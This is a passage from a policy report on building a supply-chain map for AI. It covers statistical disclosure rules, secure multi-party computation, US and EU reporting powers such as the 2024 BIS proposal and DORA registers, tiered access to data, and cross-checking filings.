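American law stops the FTC from releasing confidential commercial information, and the CMA removes such details from its published decisions. Both could still publicly describe the kinds of terms in the contracts without publishing the contracts.

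### How old is old enough?

The simplest protection is to delay publication. In past cases, the European Commission has treated figures for individual companies as historical once they were more than a year old. It also warns that the age at which data becomes historical depends on the market, and gives the example of data that is several times older than the industry's average contract length. If SK hynix's five-year memory contracts became typical, even ten-year-old data might not be historical by that standard.

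The Agri Stats settlement requires much shorter delays. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) explains that most data must be at least 45 days old on average, and information about production decisions at least 90 days old. A chicken farmer can change output within months, but a memory plant takes years to build, so a rival could use a 90-day-old expansion plan almost as well as a current one.

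Publishing market shares as ranges can hide small changes. If a map lists a supplier's share as 30% to 40%, a planner can tell that losing the supplier would be serious, but a cartel cannot detect a rise from 33% to 35%. When the supplier moves into the next range, however, readers learn that its share has just crossed 40%, which is more than the range was meant to reveal.

### The p% rule

Statistical offices often publish only the total for an industry. With few companies, even a total can reveal too much, because each company can subtract its own figure. The p% rule tests for this. If the total is *T*, the largest company's output is *x*₁ and the second largest's is *x*₂, the second company can estimate the largest as *T* − *x*₂. Its error is everyone else's output,

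*R* = *T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂

The office withholds the total if *R* is less than *p*% of *x*₁.

If *p* is 10 and three companies' outputs are 70, 25 and 5, the second-largest company could subtract its own 25 from the total of 100 and estimate the largest company's output at 75. That estimate is off by 5, which is less than 10% of 70, so the office withholds the total. If the outputs are 50, 25 and 25, the estimate is still 75, but it is off by 25, which is more than 10% of 50, so the office can publish the total.

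The table applies the rule to several AI inputs, using market shares as a stand-in for output. The DRAM shares are the revenue figures from the lawsuit, and the others come from Akimitsu and Ajinomoto.

| Input | Largest supplier | Everyone except the two largest | 10% of the largest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | 33.2% | 34.2% | 3.3% | Publish |
| HBM | About 57% | About 21% | 5.7% | Publish |
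| Advanced packaging | 90% | Less than 10% | 9% | Almost certainly withhold |
| Insulating film for high-performance chips | Over 95% | Less than 5% | 9.5% | Withhold |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% | 0% | 10% | Withhold |

A market with one or two suppliers always fails the disclosure test, because the total includes no third company's output to obscure the largest company's. A statistical office also has to check that its other tables don't reveal a total it has withheld. If it withheld the total for HBM but published totals for all memory and for all memory except HBM, anyone could subtract one from the other to get the HBM figure.

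The rule allows totals for memory, the industry in the table with a record of price-fixing. It protects one company's figure from another company working alone, but it was not designed to prevent collusion. If SK hynix and Micron told each other their outputs, they could subtract both from the HBM total and find Samsung's. The European Commission also warns that in a very tight and stable market, combined price data may be enough to show that someone has undercut the agreed price, and the others can then retaliate against everyone without knowing who did it.

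ASML is the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so it has nobody to collude with. Collusion is therefore a poor reason to hide its output, although trade secrecy or security might be a good one. The risk of collusion is greatest where a few companies make nearly all of the supply, as in memory and perhaps chip substrates. In those markets, there may be no current total that is both useful to buyers and safe to publish.

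### Computing an answer without seeing the data

An independent body, or trustee, can collect each company's figures and release only a combined result, but the companies still have to trust it. Secure multi-party computation lets several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing all the inputs.

Suppose the three companies with outputs of 50, 25 and 25 want to calculate their total. Each splits its number into three random-looking pieces that add up to it, and sends one piece to each of three computers:

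| | Computer A | Computer B | Computer C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with 50 | 12 | 71 | −33 | 50 |
| Company with 25 | −8 | 40 | −7 | 25 |
| Company with 25 | 30 | −19 | 14 | 25 |
| Sum | 34 | 92 | −26 | 100 |

Each computer adds up the pieces it received and publishes only that sum. The three sums add up to the companies' total output, but no computer receives any single company's figure. Real systems split each number so that a single piece reveals nothing about it, and more elaborate versions can also multiply and compare hidden numbers.

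Even when the inputs are hidden, the result can reveal too much, since two companies could subtract their own figures from the total. It is therefore better to ask a narrower question. A planner could ask whether the other memory makers have enough spare capacity to replace the largest plant, and receive only a yes or no. The number of questions also needs a limit, because someone who could ask whether output was above 40, then above 45, and so on would soon find the exact figure. The method cannot detect false inputs, so somebody still has to audit them.

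Farmers in Denmark used the technique in 2008 to trade contracts for growing sugar beet. About 1,200 of them submitted secret bids, and the system found the price at which supply matched demand. Danisco, the country's only sugar processor, ran one of the system's three computers but could not see any farmer's bid. A bid might have shown Danisco how low a price that farmer could accept in later negotiations.

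A later trial in Estonia came closer to a supply-chain map. Partly because of concerns about confidentiality, the president had vetoed a law requiring companies to send their sales and purchase invoices to the tax authority. Bogdanov and colleagues (2015) built a prototype that compared the seller's and buyer's records of each trade without showing the authority the invoices. Estonia then passed a revised law and collected the data directly.

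## Who could collect the data, and who should see it?

Estonia got its companies' invoices by passing a law, which a research group or a trade association cannot do. Besides legal power, a collector needs access to people who know the answers, enough independence for readers to trust the result, and money that will outlast one grant or one government.

| Collector | Access | Independence | Legal power | Durability |
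|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers using open sources | Whatever is public or visible from outside | High, if funders leave them alone | None | As long as the grants last |
| Industry body | Members' own records, if members agree | Low, because members pay for it | None | As long as members benefit |
| National regulator | Any company under its jurisdiction | Depends on the government | Orders and penalties | High under a statute, low under an executive order |
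| International body | Whatever member governments pass on | Fairly high, if no member dominates | Usually none over companies | High, but agreement is slow |

Researchers have produced nearly all the public maps so far. Liu and Turobov depended on two American philanthropic funders. A funder that pays for a new map may not want to keep paying for updates.

An industry body would be most useful for passing on warnings. Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, supports a centre where AI companies and the government would share information about threats. Such a centre could have quickly warned companies about the LiteLLM attack. It would be poorly suited to collecting output figures from three competing memory makers, for the reasons in the previous section.

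An international body would have to decide what to count before it could combine data from different countries. Brackett finds that American policymakers still lack a standard definition of the AI supply chain, and other governments may well define it differently.

A regulator has the best access of the four. The US Commerce Department has tried both asking and ordering.

### The 2021 request to chip companies

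In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent questions to chipmakers, their suppliers and their customers. Its *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) asked sellers where they made and packaged the products with the longest backlogs, who the three largest customers for each product were, and what share of its sales each customer accounted for. It also asked for delivery times, spare capacity and days of stock. Outsiders cannot fill in most of these fields.

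The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* reports more than 150 responses, including some from nearly all the major chipmakers. It also reports that officials were following up with companies that had not replied or had given thin answers. Companies could mark parts of their answers as confidential if they also filed a public version. South Korea's government and chipmakers still objected to the demand for sensitive business information, and TSMC said its answer contained no customer-specific data.

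The finding that attracted most attention was that buyers' median stock had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021. But the figure came from only 25 chip users (Knight, *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*) and covers only the 160 components that companies found hardest to buy (Electronic Design, *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip*). Buyers will have low stocks of their scarcest parts, so the figure is weak evidence about chips in general.

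It was useful for those scarce parts, though. Commerce warned that a chip plant abroad might close for two or three weeks. By the formula for a stoppage, a factory with five days of stock and no other supplier would lose 9 to 16 days of output, while one with 40 days of stock would lose none. The answers also let officials narrow the shortage to particular products, such as older microcontrollers for cars and medical devices, and identify wafer production as the main bottleneck.

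The results were less precise about demand. The U.S. Department of Commerce's account of them says demand was up to 17% above its 2019 level, but a shorter statement from the department says up to 20%. The shorter statement also describes the request as voluntary. The request was enough for the department to learn within a few months which chips were scarce, but the largest foundry could leave out the customer data needed to trace who the shortage would hurt.

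### Reports on large models and clusters

The department next tried compulsory reporting. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden directed it to collect reports from the developers of the most powerful AI models and the owners of the largest computing clusters. BIS sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September, it proposed regular reports in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register.

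A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it planned to do either of two things in the next six months:

- train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations;
- acquire a cluster with network links faster than 300 gigabits a second and a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ calculations a second.

The second threshold is equivalent to about 50,500 H100s, which would draw about 41 MW at the Abilene site's ratio of chips to power. The reports would therefore have covered sites too small for Epoch AI to find reliably. A cluster at the threshold running at full theoretical speed would take 10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 1 million seconds, or about 12 days, to complete a training run large enough to report.

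BIS would then have asked each company about matters such as the location of its clusters, the ownership of its model weights, its security and its safety tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS thought no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2024).

The reports would not have been directly useful for a public map. BIS proposed to collect them under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information about American industry. Officials may not publish information collected this way unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence.

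The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected that BIS was using an emergency law for something that was neither an emergency nor directly about weapons production. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, considered this a reasonable political complaint but a weak legal one, because Congress had worded section 705 broadly and defined national defence to include critical infrastructure. Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have had to report, did not oppose compulsory reporting itself. Anthropic wanted to report twice a year instead of four times and to have longer to answer, while OpenAI wanted standard questions and limits on what officials could do with the answers.

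Bullock expected the reports to last unless the next administration scrapped them. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day in office. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) noted soon afterwards that many rules the order had called for remained in place until agencies rescinded them. But the quarterly reports were still only a proposal, which BIS apparently never completed.

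Trump's decision removed the instruction to collect the reports but left the power to demand them in place. Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026) describes a survey of about 500 manufacturers that began this November under section 705. A future president could use section 705 to restart AI reporting, and another could stop it again. If Congress required the reports by statute, ending the requirement would take another vote in Congress.

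### A register for European finance

The EU has gone further in finance, where supervisors worry that many banks may rely on the same technology company. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts for information technology services. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how three EU authorities collected these registers, worked with national supervisors to assess the providers, and notified those they considered critical. Those providers could object before the final decision.

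The designation rests on four criteria, as Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes. The authorities consider:

- how badly a large failure at the provider would disrupt financial services;
- how important the firms that rely on the provider are;
- how far those firms need it for critical or important functions;
- how hard it would be to replace.

On 18 November 2025, the European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical ICT third-party providers under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). They keep the providers' contracts confidential. The 19 providers on the list now come under direct EU oversight. According to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, they include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data-centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms. PayTechLaw's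 *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* also names Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom.

The best feature to copy is that buyers do the reporting. Each bank knows its own contracts, and supervisors can combine thousands of registers to find dependencies that no single bank can see. In the case of the doctor's chatbot, the hospital would name the chatbot's maker, the maker would name the developer of the base model, and the developer would name its cloud provider and region. Each would need to know only its direct suppliers. If they all used Legal Entity Identifiers, a regulator could link the three filings, do the same for other hospitals, and perhaps discover that chatbots in 50 hospitals run in the same cloud region.

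Publishing the conclusion without the contracts would also suit AI. A saboteur would learn little about where to attack from reading that European banks rely on Amazon, but would find the combined registers valuable. The right to object also matters, because a provider may know about back-up arrangements that its customers have left out.

Other parts of the system would be harder to transfer. Financial firms already have a supervisor that can inspect them, but a start-up that sells chatbots usually doesn't. Requiring every business that uses AI to file would also produce many filings of little value, so it would be sensible to begin with large developers, cloud providers and essential services such as hospitals. Even then, a register of contracts would miss free libraries such as numpy. It would include Ajinomoto's film only if every company between the chatbot and the substrate maker had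 to file too.

### Powers that already exist

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, and any other information it needs to check that they comply. Its AI Office first used this power in August 2026, in the requests about missing training-data summaries. The documents must cover, among other things, the computing power and energy used for training. The Act doesn't specifically require the name of the cloud company or the chip supplier, so the Commission could ask for those names only if it needed them to check compliance. Officials must also protect any trade secrets they receive, so the answers will not go straight into a public map.

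Under the EU's Chips Act of 2023, the Commission normally monitors the chip industry using public data and information that companies volunteer. It can compel companies to report their production capacity only after EU governments have declared a supply crisis. Buyers need this information earlier, so that they can build up stock or approve a second supplier before a shortage.

The US government's powers to collect data on chips come mainly from export controls. A rule from January 2025 introduced chip-related reporting on certain higher-risk customers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) confirms that it was still in effect in mid-2026. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, foundries and packaging firms now need a licence to transfer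 certain advanced chips if the designer is not on an approved list or otherwise authorised, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Officials should learn more from these rules about unfamiliar designers, which are the most likely to be front companies, but they will learn little about how TSMC divides its capacity between Nvidia and Google.

Pax Silica, an initiative of the US State Department, brings allied governments together on supply chains for chips and critical minerals. Brackett treats it as a sign that securing the AI supply chain has become part of wider industrial and foreign policy. Members can use Pax Silica to compare what they know, but it cannot compel companies to provide information, and China is not a member.

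The Commission therefore has a broad power to collect information about models and a delayed one for chips. American officials can demand almost any information from American industry, but they currently ask about AI mostly to stop exports. Neither the Commission nor the US government is required to map the supply chain.

### Three levels of access

Companies will tell a regulator things they would never publish, but others can't act on a warning that only the regulator sees. Each field in the record should therefore have its own level of access: open to everyone, open to vetted researchers and affected firms, or open only to authorities.

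| Field | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity and owner | Open to all | People need names to trace a fault or find out who is responsible; a little-known supplier could apply for the second level |
| Item supplied | Open to all | A warning is useless without the exact component and version |
| Quantity or share | Authorities only | Rivals could use recent figures to collude |
| Place of production | Researchers and affected firms | Customers need to know the plant, but so does a saboteur; the country can be public |
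| Start and end dates | Open to all | Readers can see whether an entry is out of date; the expiry date of a current contract can wait, because rivals could time their offers to it |
| Substitutes | Open to all | The names are usually known already; spare capacity belongs with quantities |
| Time to switch | Researchers and affected firms | Buyers need it to plan, but it also shows how much leverage a supplier has |
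| Stock held | Authorities only | It shows when a stoppage would do the most damage; a supplier can tell its own customers |
| Source | Open to all | Readers can check the entry; for a confidential filing, the type of document is enough |
| Level of confidence | Open to all | Readers need to know how far to rely on the entry |

These are defaults for organisations and would not suit every case, such as the inventory of one hospital's software.

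The second level needs the most care. An affected firm should see only its own part of the chain, and some customers also compete with their suppliers, as Anthropic does with Google. A record that helped one of them plan could give the other information about its competitor. In such cases the regulator could send a warning ("your two suppliers depend on the same plant") and withhold the details.

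Vetted researchers could work on the regulator's computers, where officials would check results for company secrets before releasing them. Diem and colleagues' work with Hungarian tax records shows how much researchers can publish from company data that the public never sees. A researcher who needs stock levels to calculate how long a shortage would last could do so on those computers and receive only the answer. Researchers could also act as a check on the regulator by reporting dangerous dependencies it had overlooked. For that to work, someone other than the regulator should decide who gets access.

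### Cost, false reports and updates

Filing would take the largest companies fairly little time. BIS estimated that its 2024 proposal would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if 15 reported. A complete map entry would require more than the BIS proposal did, and DORA-style registers would spread the work over thousands of smaller firms.

Reading the reports may be the harder part to pay for. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* reports that BIS's investigators have more cases than they can handle. For 2027, the agency has asked to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, and has also asked for money to hire engineers who understand complex supply chains.

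The same article reports that BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, which might make a company hesitate to describe its customers in detail to an agency that could use the answers to fine it. A statistical office that promised never to pass on individual answers would probably get franker ones, but it could not report a smuggler it found in the data. A government that wants data for both planning and enforcement may need a separate collector for each.

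BIS's 2024 proposal would have given companies 14 days to correct an incomplete filing, but a complete filing can still be false. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no existing rule came with an independent technical way to verify how much computing power a developer had used, or to detect training runs that the developer had not declared or had split up to stay below the threshold.

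Comparing filings from both sides of a contract would catch some errors. Suppose a developer reports a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, and its only cloud provider reports renting it a cluster with a top speed of 10²⁰ a second for 20 days. The cluster could have done at most

10²⁰ × 20 × 86,400 = 1.7 × 10²⁶

calculations in that time. Either one of the filings is wrong or the developer used another cluster. The comparison can't expose two companies that agree on the same false story, so inspectors would still have to visit some sites and examine contracts at random. Many errors would be innocent. When the EU authorities tried out the DORA registers in 2024, fewer than one in ten passed every check on the quality of the data.

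Entries also have to stay current. The stock figures from the 2021 request were at least four months old when Commerce published them, according to Knight, and a five-day stock can run out within a week. For facts that change more slowly, the 2024 proposal would have required a company with nothing new to report to say so for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing, so officials could distinguish "no change" from "no answer". A public map could similarly mark any entry that nobody had confirmed for a year, but companies should report the loss of a sole supplier at once.

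### What governments would rather not show

Governments that demand openness from companies can be secretive about their own weak points. BIS finished an investigation into America's dependence on imported chips in December 2025. A month later, Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions On Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026) noted that the government had not released the report, although the law requires a public version eventually. The president's proclamation announcing tariffs quoted the report's finding that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. The figure supported the tariffs, but nobody outside the government could check how BIS had arrived at it.

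The reluctance is stronger between governments, even friendly ones, because the members of a group like Pax Silica are also one another's suppliers. A country that admits it has two weeks' stock of an input tells the exporting country how soon a threat to cut off supply would work. Each government would like to see the others' records while hiding its own, so a shared map may show its members' strengths more fully than their weaknesses.

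A group of governments could start by sharing less revealing information. Members could exchange the names of suppliers they all consider critical, agree to warn each other when a plant stops production, and pool their stock figures so that each sees only the total. A government that refuses still cannot hide everything, because most of its imports also appear in another country's records. For example, ASML's accounts and Dutch export data reveal something about every country that buys ASML's machines.
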